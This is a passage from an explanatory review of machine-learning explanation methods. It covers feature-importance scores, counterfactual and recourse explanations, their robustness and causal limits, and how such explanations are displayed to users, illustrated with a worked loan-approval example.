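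Some of these results depend on how the tests were set up. The recourse test used the rule that raising a feature would help if its score was above some threshold. That rule ignores whether the feature is above or below the baseline, so it can fail even for a linear model, as the refused applicant's −20 for income shows. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline set every feature to its minimum, since no feature can then be below it. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because researchers already use scores in this way, so the experiments are a fair test of common practice but weaker evidence about what a careful reader could learn from the scores. The image tests also used single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap.

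### Asking the model directly

The theorem does not apply if the reader knows that the model is linear. Even when it does apply, the gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in the feature, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the case being explained. Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and look at the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs this takes. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ of the case, and knows that it never changes by more than L per unit of the feature. They try n random values in that range and report an effect if the output ever moves. This test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is at least

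1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output within a 5% change in the feature. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together. Detecting the same effect with over 90% probability takes about 20,000 runs when ten features have to change at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark.

Feature-importance methods don't necessarily take less computation than running the model directly. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 1,500 sets of features and 40 reference cases for each SHAP explanation, or 60,000 combinations to run through the model. For a specific question about one feature, a handful of direct runs would take less computation and be more reliable. SHAP's advantage is that it summarizes all the features for readers who have no specific question yet.

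### When methods disagree

Many practitioners use more than one method as a safeguard. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether their scores were positive or negative. Almost all thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

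Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on four datasets, with enough samples that random variation should have been small. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which were compared on regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared on individual pixels.

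Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In the loan model, the gradients rank years in the job first, debt second and income last. The refused applicant's SHAP scores, measured against a blank application, rank them in the reverse order. Sarpong and Commey argue that it would be strange if such methods agreed. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, and use the same baseline and value function. They then recommend checking for sampling error. They would call a difference a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

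Few practitioners seem to work this way. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for their choices were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data (23%). Relying on intuition is risky when looking for faults in a model, because an accurate explanation of a faulty model may well look wrong.

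The paper reports that 86% of responses described either a personal rule of thumb for resolving disagreements between explanations or no way to resolve them. This figure is based on the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was.

### Scores that change from run to run

LIME and Kernel SHAP also give somewhat different scores when run again on the same case, because both rely on random samples. Patel measured this by explaining a model's predictions for the same 120 people several times. The model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP, but the two methods had unequal computing budgets, so the ratio is specific to these settings.

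Patel also replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the model. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for only 0.8 to 5.8% of people. But for 45 to 94% of people, the class stayed the same while the SHAP score for age moved more than random variation would normally explain. The ranking of the features hardly changed, so in this experiment it was much more dependable than the exact score for age.

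Retraining a model can also change how its features rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated. Over 20 retrainings that differ only in their random starting point, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. SHAP is correct each time, because the retrained models rely on different features. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore give similar applicants different main reasons for similar decisions.

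Stability is worth measuring, but it does not guarantee a good explanation. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index equal to 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation after a small disturbance, such as noise in the input or a minor model update. The paper reports widespread instability in SHAP and Integrated Gradients. However, a method that gave every applicant the same explanation would have a Δ of zero and a perfect index of 1. The paper therefore presents the index as a supplement to tests of faithfulness.

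### Heatmaps of a randomised network

With images, a particular worry is that an explanation stays the same whatever the network has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check for saliency maps: replace a trained network's weights with random ones and draw the heatmap again. This erases what the network learned, so if the heatmap looks much the same, it cannot depend on that learning. It may only trace the outlines of objects in the picture, which a viewer can easily mistake for the evidence the network used. A companion check retrains the network on shuffled labels instead.

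Sarpong and Commey associate failing these checks with methods that alter the rules of the backward pass through the network, such as guided backpropagation. They recommend running the checks on any image method but call them necessary, not sufficient. A heatmap can change completely when the network's weights change and still be a poor guide to the original network. Integrated Gradients, for example, depends on the weights, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still applies to it.

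### From the model to the world

Even a reader who knows exactly how a model responds to a feature has learned only about the model, not the world it describes. Sarpong and Commey list three claims they have seen in published applied research: that a feature caused a prediction, that increasing the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that the feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. None of these follows from a standard feature-importance score without strong further assumptions.

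The loan model gives 4 points for each year in the job. Suppose it does so because people with steady lives tend both to stay in their jobs and to repay their loans, and staying in a job does not itself make people repay. Years in the job would then help predict repayment, and the feature's SHAP scores would correctly describe the model. But the bank would not reduce defaults by persuading borrowers to stay in their jobs.

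The word "intervention" adds to the confusion. In Janzing and colleagues' argument for treating features as independent, interventions are changes to the model's inputs, and running the model shows their effects. It does not show what would happen to a borrower who stayed another year. *Null importance* describes causal Shapley values, which build the effects of interventions into the value function. Using these scores as evidence about borrowers requires knowing which features affect which others in the world, and that knowledge has to come from outside the model.

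## How counterfactual explanations are found, and what they leave out

Counterfactual methods automate the direct test from the previous section. They change the input and run the model again, usually to find the smallest change that gives a different output. The result is true of the model. An applicant with an income of 41,000 euros, a debt of 10,000 and 2 years in her job would get the loan. But many other altered inputs would also get her the loan, and none of them is yet a plan she can carry out.

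### Explaining a decision without opening the model

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), during a debate over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that it is extremely hard to convey millions of interacting variables to a lay person, and that companies resist disclosure because it could expose trade secrets or help people game the system. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. None of these aims requires knowing the model's internal logic. For example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 may only need to know that the lender would have approved it at £45,000.

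To find the altered input x′, they solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the original input, x′ is the counterfactual input, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises moving away from x. λ sets the weight of the first term. In practice, the software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

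Suppose the search may change only the loan applicant's income, each thousand euros adds 1 to the distance, and the target score is 60. With λ = 0.1, the search stops at an income of 39,750 euros and a score of 57.5, because raising the income further would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. With λ = 1 it stops at 40,875 euros, and with λ = 10 at about 40,990, just short of the 41,000 she needs.

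The procedure resembles training, except that the model's weights stay fixed while the input changes, so the software that trains a neural network can also run the search. The search can settle on a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. For models without usable gradients, other researchers use methods such as genetic algorithms, which only require running the model.

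### Which answer is closest?

The applicant can gain the 22 points she lacks by earning more, owing less, staying longer in her job, or by a mix of these. To say which option is closest to her current situation, the bank has to decide how many euros of income or debt count as much as a year in the job.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

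d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance between people's values and the median value, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. The table shows the distances for two banks that use the same formula but have different customers. At bank A, the MADs are 10,000 euros for income, 5,000 for debt and 2 years for time in the job. At bank B, they are 4,000 euros, 3,000 euros and 4 years.

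| Way to reach 60 points | Distance at bank A | Distance at bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 41,000 | 1.10 | 2.75 |
| Debt of about 2,700 | 1.47 | 2.44 |
| 7.5 years in the job | 2.75 | 1.38 |
| Income of 35,000 and 5 years | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Bank A would tell her to earn more and bank B would tell her to stay in her job, even though she and the formula are the same in both cases. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such scales are arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. The spread of values among a bank's customers is a poor guide to how much money, effort or time a change would take her, and these also vary from person to person.

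The closest answer also depends on how the distance formula combines the changes. The last row combines 5/11 of the income change with 6/11 of the change in years, so its distance always lies between the distances of those two changes made alone, and it can never be the single closest answer. Squaring the changes before adding them would favour several small changes over one large one. With squaring, if each thousand euros and each year counted equally, the closest answer would be an income of about 31,500, a debt of about 7,700 and just over 5 years in the job.

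Wachter and colleagues saw a stronger effect in a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the counterfactual found with unscaled squared distances had a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an exam score of 20.6. The one found with the MAD formula kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

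Two sensible measures can select different counterfactuals. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros who is refused a loan. The refusal has five valid counterfactuals. The one with the fewest changes raises her income by 3,000 euros and changes her sex to male. The closest by scaled distance raises her income by 1,000 euros, gives her a permanent job and makes her a year older. A lender could choose the measure after seeing which counterfactual each one selects, a problem for auditors that a later section discusses.

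### Few changes, plausible values and feasible steps

Closeness alone does not make a counterfactual useful, so later methods add other requirements. One is *sparsity*, which means changing few features. Minimising the sum of absolute changes, as in the MAD formula, already tends to leave most features unchanged. A method can also count the changed features, but a gradient search cannot easily minimise a count. DiCE, the method in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019), therefore leaves the count out of its search and adjusts the counterfactuals afterwards.

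A counterfactual must also be *plausible*. In the law-school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the first searches returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the closer result. More generally, a method can restrict x′ to a set of plausible inputs, such as those in regions where real cases are common.

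Without such a restriction, a search for counterfactuals on images can produce adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, often without any change that a person would notice. DeepFool, a well-known way to make them, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". The altered image is a valid counterfactual because the classifier does give it a different label. But the change is usually spread thinly over many pixels, and the result seems to lie slightly outside the range of real images. It shows a viewer that the classifier is fragile, but not how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. Wachter and colleagues conclude that coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close to the original, and that counterfactuals for images need further research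 before people can rely on them.

A plausible input may still be out of reach for a particular person. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, reserve the word *feasible* for changes that someone can actually make. They describe a version of the search, due to Ustun and colleagues, that replaces distance with a cost and allows only feasible changes:

min over δ: cost(δ; x), such that f(x + δ) gives the wanted decision, x + δ is plausible and δ is feasible

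Here δ is the list of changes to the features. The feasibility constraint can rule out changes to race or allow age only to increase. Karimi and colleagues add that some features can change only indirectly. A person cannot set her credit score, for example, but it may rise when her salary or savings do. DiCE lets users choose which features may change. Users can also set limits, such as an income of no more than 200,000.

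### Several different answers

A lender rarely knows which change would be easiest for an applicant. DiCE therefore produces several counterfactuals at once and rewards them for differing from one another. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that don't produce the wanted decision, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The third rewards diversity through the determinant of a matrix K, whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². It is 0 when the two are identical, 0.75 when D is 1, and close to 1 when they are far apart. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between closeness to the original input and diversity.

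DiCE also changes the penalty for failing to reach the desired decision. Suppose a model approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.5. A squared penalty with a target of 1 would keep pushing an applicant's probability towards 1 even after it had reached 0.6, which would add needless changes to the explanation. The penalty in DiCE falls to zero at about 0.73, which leaves some margin above the threshold.

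On four datasets, including one of real loans, DiCE produced much more diverse counterfactuals than earlier methods. Mothilal and colleagues also tested how much a set of counterfactuals conveys about the model near the original case. As a stand-in for a person who reasons from examples, they used a simple program that labeled each new case to match the most similar example it had been given. The program imitated the model about as well as LIME did, though they acknowledge that it cannot replace experiments with people.

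Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, unlike LIME's explanations, are always truthful because they report the model's actual outputs rather than those of a simplified copy. This is true of each counterfactual on its own, but it does not guarantee that a reader will draw true conclusions about other inputs.

Offering more counterfactuals can also reveal the provider's model. The refused applicant could earn 11,000 euros more, owe about 7,300 less, or stay 5.5 years longer. Since these changes have the same effect, the weights of income, debt and years must be in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4. Anyone who knew that the model was linear could then reproduce all the bank's decisions. Barocas and colleagues see a general tension, because enough counterfactuals to suit everyone would eventually reveal the model, and firms that want to protect it are unlikely to provide them.

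### Ranges instead of single points

A single counterfactual gives exact values, which people can rarely match. If the applicant ends up with an income of 39,000 euros and a debt of 9,000, the counterfactual that specifies 41,000 euros does not show whether she would get the loan. Region-based methods, also called interval methods, return a range for each feature instead. The bank might say that she would be approved with an income of 36,000 to 45,000 euros, a debt of 4,000 to 8,000, and 3 to 6 years in the job.

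Every combination within these ranges works. The least favourable one combines the lowest income, the highest debt and the fewest years, and scores 72 − 24 + 12 = 60 points. If the bank lowered the bottom of the income range to 34,000, most combinations would still work, but the least favourable would score only 56.

With a complex model, checking one corner of the ranges is not enough to verify them. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, report that two such methods, LORE and LEWIS, do not guarantee that every point in a region is valid, while their own method, FACET, does. Without that guarantee, someone could spend years reaching a range that the explanation said would lead to approval and still be refused.

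Ranges do not cover every route to approval. For example, an income of 41,000 with a debt of 10,000 is enough for approval, even though it lies outside the bank's ranges. A later section covers experiments on people that compared points with ranges, by VanNostrand and colleagues and by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*.

### Features left unchanged

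The sentence about 41,000 euros mentions debt only as unchanged, although debt lowered the applicant's score by 30 points. A counterfactual lists changes that are enough to alter the decision, but other changes may also be enough. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one kind of sufficient reason.

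A counterfactual may leave a feature unchanged even when that feature matters to the model, which is a particular concern with discrimination. In the law-school test with the MAD formula, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white, while those for the three white students left race unchanged. The same network, which used race, made all five predictions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that if the closest counterfactual changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but the model may still depend on race if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. They think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to uncover systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

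The feasibility constraint can make this worse. A search that cannot change race or sex will never include them in an explanation, however heavily the model relies on them. Barocas and colleagues warn that applicants may then believe the decision depended on things under their control. A person who wants advice therefore needs a search that leaves out fixed characteristics, while a person who wants to contest a decision needs one that includes them.

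### From a changed input to an action

The counterfactual "With an income of 41,000 euros, and the same debt and time in your job" describes a changed application form. The applicant has to act to raise her actual income, and what she does may change other features too. If she moves to a new job that pays 41,000 euros, her years in the job fall to 0 and her score is 82 − 30 + 0 = 52, so the bank refuses her again. To be approved, she would need a new job that pays 45,000 euros.

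Barocas and colleagues use the same pair of features, income and length of employment, to show that a counterfactual can also overstate the change a person needs. If the applicant stays in her job and gets a raise, she needs an income of less than 41,000, because each year in the job adds 4 points. After three years, 35,000 is enough, and after five and a half years she would qualify without a raise.

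The bank's sentence at least mentions time in the job. A shorter version, "with an income of 41,000 euros, you would have got the loan", would give her no reason to think that changing jobs could hurt her chances. Barocas and colleagues point out that people change features for their own reasons, for example by taking a new job for its health insurance, and may unknowingly undo the effect of the advice.

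They also warn that the advice may mislead if moving towards the target does not steadily improve the applicant's chances. They imagine a lender's model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target loses out. Loans also come at different interest rates. A counterfactual for a loan at a high rate may not help someone who wants a low one, and a lender could choose to give the counterfactual for the rate that earns it the most. To give better advice, a lender would have to collect far more private information about the applicant, including her health, family and plans.

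Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent, and they give two reasons for accepting this. First, people also use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. If the bank recorded the applicant's debt wrongly, correcting the entry changes nothing else, so independence is a sensible assumption for someone contesting a decision. Second, accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to lay people. Neither reason helps the applicant who changes jobs, because that can change other features too.

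Karimi and colleagues tackle her problem by searching over actions instead of inputs. Their method needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others in the world. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant has a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000, which comes to 200,000. Standard counterfactuals would ask for a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. The method works out the effect of a raise in three steps:

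1. *Abduction*: find the part of the applicant's balance that her salary does not account for. This is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. *Action*: set the salary to a new value, here 85,000.
3. *Prediction*: recompute the features that depend on salary. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of 10,000 is enough, rather than 25,000. The method searches for the easiest action that is predicted to change the decision. Karimi and colleagues also prove that, in general, changing only the features named in a standard counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the input it describes only if those features affect no others.

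They tested the method on German credit data. For a man of 32 who wanted to borrow 1,938 dollars over 24 months, the standard counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing 800 dollars less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people, the standard advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one type of model and 65% more with another.

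These figures depend on the causal model being correct. Karimi and colleagues chose which features affect which and fitted the equations to the data. If the model is correct, their method can never do worse than the standard one, because it searches all feasible actions, including those the standard one would suggest. The experiment therefore shows how large the gain might be, but not whether a bank could build a causal model good enough to achieve it.

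### When the model changes

The applicant may take years to reach an income of 41,000 euros. If the bank has raised its threshold to 65 points by then, her 60 points will no longer be enough and she will need an income of 43,500 euros. Counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to such changes because the search stops as soon as the decision flips. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the best counterfactuals by the usual measure often lie close to the boundary between the two decisions, where even retraining the model with a different random start can reverse the decision.

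Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often counterfactuals stay valid when a model changes. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets, one of which covered applications for home-equity credit, and generated counterfactuals for cases that the networks had classified unfavourably. They then made 200 changed versions of each network. Some had a different random start or design, some had slightly different training data, and others had small random changes to their weights. Counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues remained valid in 52% to 68% of tests, depending on the dataset, with the lowest rate on the credit data.

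The changes to the networks were modest. Retraining on a random resample of the data altered the most predictions, about 5% on average. After such an update, a bank could reasonably conclude that little had changed, although much of the advice it had given would no longer work.

Several methods try to produce advice that still works after the model changes. The table gives results for six of them and for the original method. "Still valid" is the average share of all requests that produced a working counterfactual which also worked under the changed networks. "Distance" is the average change per feature, scaled by that feature's MAD.

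| Method | How it tries to make advice last | Credit: still valid | Credit: distance | Breast cancer: still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | It does not try | 52.0% | 0.44 | 67.8% |
| RBR | Prepares for the worst of a range of possible data distributions | 65.2% | 0.49 | 77.1% |
| ROAR-LIME | Prepares for the worst small change to a LIME approximation of the model | 86.2% | 0.48 | 94.6% |
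| APΔS | Tests each answer against random small changes to the network's weights | 93.8% | 0.36 | 53.1% |
| BetaRCE | Tests each answer against 32 retrained networks | 97.7% | 0.92 | 97.0% |
| RNCE | Proves that each answer survives any weight change up to a set size | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% |
| RobX (balanced setting) | Moves the answer to where small changes to the input matter little | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% |

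On the credit data, the three most dependable methods required about twice as much change as the original method. In the toy loan, this is like telling the applicant to aim for more than 60 points in case the threshold rises, which makes her more likely to succeed but gives her further to go. However, a greater distance does not ensure success. Pointing people to the nearest approved case in the data required a distance of 0.86 and held up only 83% of the time.

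APΔS's guarantee covers small changes to a model's weights, but not retraining from a new random start, which is what a bank does when it retrains its model. On the breast-cancer data, its counterfactuals survived 94% of the small changes but only 11% of the retrainings. RNCE's proof has the same limit. Its counterfactuals did survive retraining here, but Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that another way of retraining could invalidate many of them without contradicting the proof.

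The changes were simulated and the networks were small, so 52% is not an estimate of how often the advice would fail real borrowers. Banks could retrain less often, or change their models more drastically when they do. The experiment does show that a bank can choose how much margin to build into its advice. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) turns this choice into a single setting, the minimum average probability of approval across a collection of models.

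### When many people follow the advice

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree makes people better programmers, but GitHub activity is only a sign of skill, and people can fake it with tools that post automatic updates. If the company advises applicants to be more active on GitHub and many of them fake it, activity will stop predicting skill. The retrained model will then give activity no weight and reject the people who followed the advice.

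The bank could face the same problem with time in the job. Suppose again that time in the job predicts repayment only because it is a sign of a steady life. If the bank advises thousands of refused applicants to stay in their jobs, time in the job will become a weaker sign of steadiness. A retrained model might give 2 points a year instead of 4. The applicant who waited until she had 7.5 years in the job would then score 60 − 30 + 15 = 45 and be refused again.

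The causal method of Karimi and colleagues does not prevent this, because it selects the easiest action that changes the model's decision. König and colleagues recommend a stricter method that selects the easiest action likely to make the person actually qualified. They compared the methods in five artificial settings and one that used real data on college students' grades. In the college setting, retraining the model cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard or causal advice by nearly 80%. With the stricter method, acceptance rates stayed the same in all six settings. König and colleagues had deliberately made signs of qualification easier to change than its causes, so the drop reflects an unfavourable case.

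Even advice to improve a real cause can fail. In one constructed example, the model rejects only people with little autonomy, an unobserved quality that helps make people good programmers. When they follow the advice to get degrees, the average degree-holder becomes less qualified than before. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including them. König and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain assumptions about how the features arise, but a provider would need to know whether those assumptions hold.

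Another remedy is legal and needs no causal knowledge. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. The applicant who reached 41,000 euros, with the same debt and time in her job, would then get her loan even if the bank had raised its threshold to 65. The bank would bear the risk of retraining its model and of lending to people who had changed what the model measures without becoming more likely to repay.

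## How explanations are displayed to users and written into legal notices

Most people see an explanation as a chart, a coloured image, a sentence or a form letter rather than as raw feature scores or a list of altered inputs, and readers can misread each format in its own way. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, cite earlier reviews that found most displays are static and designers rely mainly on charts and text.

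### Charts, heatmaps and highlighted words

SHAP's software draws three common charts of a single output. Measured against a blank application, the refused loan applicant's scores are +60 for income, −30 for debt and +8 for years in the job, which add up to her 38 points.

A *bar chart* gives each feature one bar, which extends right from a zero line if the feature's score is positive and left if it is negative. Longer bars mark the features that counted more. A plain bar chart doesn't show the baseline or the final output, so a reader could easily mistake the bars for shares of the decision and think, for example, that income made up 60% of it.

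A *waterfall plot* starts each bar where the last one ended. Read from the bottom, the applicant's plot starts at the baseline of 0, rises to 8 for her years in the job, falls to −22 for her debt and climbs to an output of 38 for her income. The software sorts the features by the size of their scores, but readers can easily mistake this for the order in which the model used them.

A *force plot* shows the scores along one horizontal line. Positive scores form a red block that pushes right, negative scores form a blue block that pushes left, and the two meet at the model's output. Here the red block is 68 points long, the blue one is 30, and they meet at 38. The plot doesn't show the bank's threshold of 60, so a reader might mistake the meeting point for the line between approval and refusal, or conclude from the longer red block that the bank should have approved her.

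A *heatmap* colours the parts of an image according to their scores. Some methods drop the sign of the score, so the viewer needs to know whether a bright colour means support for the label or influence in either direction. Even a viewer who knows this can see only which part of the image mattered, not which property of that part. If the brightest patch covers a dog's ear, a viewer may conclude that the classifier recognised an ear, when it may have responded to the texture of the fur.

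*Highlighted words* work in the same way, with darker shading for larger scores. Each score describes a word's contribution within the whole text, so the shaded words alone might not produce the same output, though a reader may assume they would.

### Sentences, tables and sliders

Sentences look easier than charts, but the numbers in them can be just as hard to interpret. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates cancer risk. For an invented 65-year-old woman with a risk of 31.9%, the explanation listed how much each feature had raised or lowered the figure:

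| Feature | Stated effect on risk |
|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8% |
| Age | +28.7% |
| Indigestion | +22.1% |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7% |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3% |
| Body mass index | −2.2% |

Each figure is the change in the woman's estimated risk when that feature alone returns to a healthy baseline value. Without the difficulty swallowing, for example, the estimate would fall to about 1%. Unlike SHAP scores, these figures are not meant to be added together, and their sum is 108%, more than three times her entire risk. The effects overlap because the features compound one another, so removing either the difficulty swallowing or the extra years of age eliminates most of the risk.

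Counterfactuals often appear in a table, with the person's own values in the top row, altered versions below, and a dash wherever a value stays the same. The reader has to treat each row as a complete alternative. Suppose one row gives the loan applicant an income of 35,000 euros and 5 years in her job, and another gives her 38,000 euros and 3.5 years. Either combination scores 60 points. If she takes the lower income from the first row and the shorter time from the second, she gets only 54.

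*What-if controls* let people change the inputs and watch the output. To learn what one feature does, the user has to move one slider at a time. Suppose the applicant first moves her income to 35,000 euros and then her time in the job to 5 years. The decision flips at the second move, so she may attribute it entirely to the extra years, although neither change would have been enough alone.

A chart can also show how an output changes across a feature's whole range, so readers don't have to work this out themselves. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) used both this kind of chart and separate examples to explain how confident a model was, and reports that counterfactual explanations helped people understand the model.

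### Do more elaborate charts help?

Even specialists have trouble understanding the charts that explanation tools produce. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two of these tools, one of them SHAP, and surveyed 197 data scientists. They found that many participants trusted the tools too much and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

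*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three SHAP charts. Its two online experiments recruited a total of 546 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw two of the charts, each explaining a model's predicted price for a house in Boston, and answered nine questions about each. Two questions covered importance, such as whether a feature was among the three largest contributors. Four covered the direction of a feature's effect, and three covered additivity, such as the combined effect of two features.

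In the first experiment, with 267 people, the waterfall plot made no detectable difference compared with the bar chart when people saw it first. One would expect it to help with the last three questions, because it shows additivity and the bar chart does not. When people saw it second, it did slightly better than the bar chart on direction and additivity. The force plot did worse than the bar chart on questions about importance, with about half the odds of a correct answer. This gap appeared only when people saw the force plot first, perhaps because those who saw it second had learned from the other chart.

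Two odd design choices might have caused some of the trouble. SHAP's waterfall plot runs from bottom to top, and its force plot puts positive scores on the left. The second experiment, with 279 people, reversed both. Participants' scores did not clearly improve, although the force plot's disadvantage may have shrunk. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts and advise against force plots. They note that the force plot was the only one laid out horizontally, which may explain part of its poor result.

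In the combined data, participants who reported more AI knowledge found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

None of the three charts corrected a more serious misunderstanding. Two of the questions about direction asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP scores alone cannot show this, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime must mean cheaper houses. If so, these readers wrongly believed that the chart had confirmed their own assumptions about the model.

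### Text or graphics

Rago and colleagues tested chart and text explanations with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP bar charts. Half also saw simpler one-feature-at-a-time scores as a chart, and the other half saw those scores as text. Members of the public rated their understanding of the text at 6.6 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for the SHAP charts and 5.5 for the charts of the simpler scores. Their preference seems to have come from the text format rather than the simpler calculation. The medical students also rated the text above the SHAP charts, but rated the charts of the simpler scores about the same as the text. The experiment had no text version of SHAP, so it could not fully separate the effect of the format from that of the method.

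People can read a feature-importance chart correctly without knowing what its numbers mean. Among the participants, 72% of the public and 86% of the medical students correctly named the most important feature at least three times out of four. But when asked to pick the right definition of a feature's percentage from four options, both groups performed at about chance level for SHAP, and only the medical students did reliably better than chance for the simpler scores. Rago and colleagues found no evidence that either kind of percentage was easier to define than the other.

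Another experiment, with 280 online participants, tested three types of explanation, each presented as either a graphic or text. Participants saw predictions of reoffending or obesity, explained by feature importance, counterfactuals or rules (conditions that are enough to produce the output). A control group saw no explanation. Participants then selected the features they thought the model had used, and the researchers compared their selections with the features named in the explanation.

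The type of explanation mattered more than the format. For obesity, typically about 90% of the features people selected matched the explanation when they saw rules. More than half matched with feature importance, and about 30% with counterfactuals, no better than in the control group. This scoring disadvantages counterfactuals because someone who reads that two changes would alter the output may sensibly suspect that the model also uses other features, and would lose marks for selecting them.

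In the obesity task, people found more of the features named by feature-importance and rule explanations with text than with graphics, but the reverse was true for counterfactuals. The reoffending task showed no such pattern. Graphics also raised people's confidence in their answers about obesity. Each combination of task, explanation type and format had only 20 people, so these differences are weak grounds for choosing one format over another.

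### Giving users control

Sliders may help because they let people test their own ideas about a model. Earlier studies comparing interactive explanations with static ones found mixed results. In many of them, the interactive version also let people discover more about the model, so any benefit might have come from the extra information rather than the interactivity.

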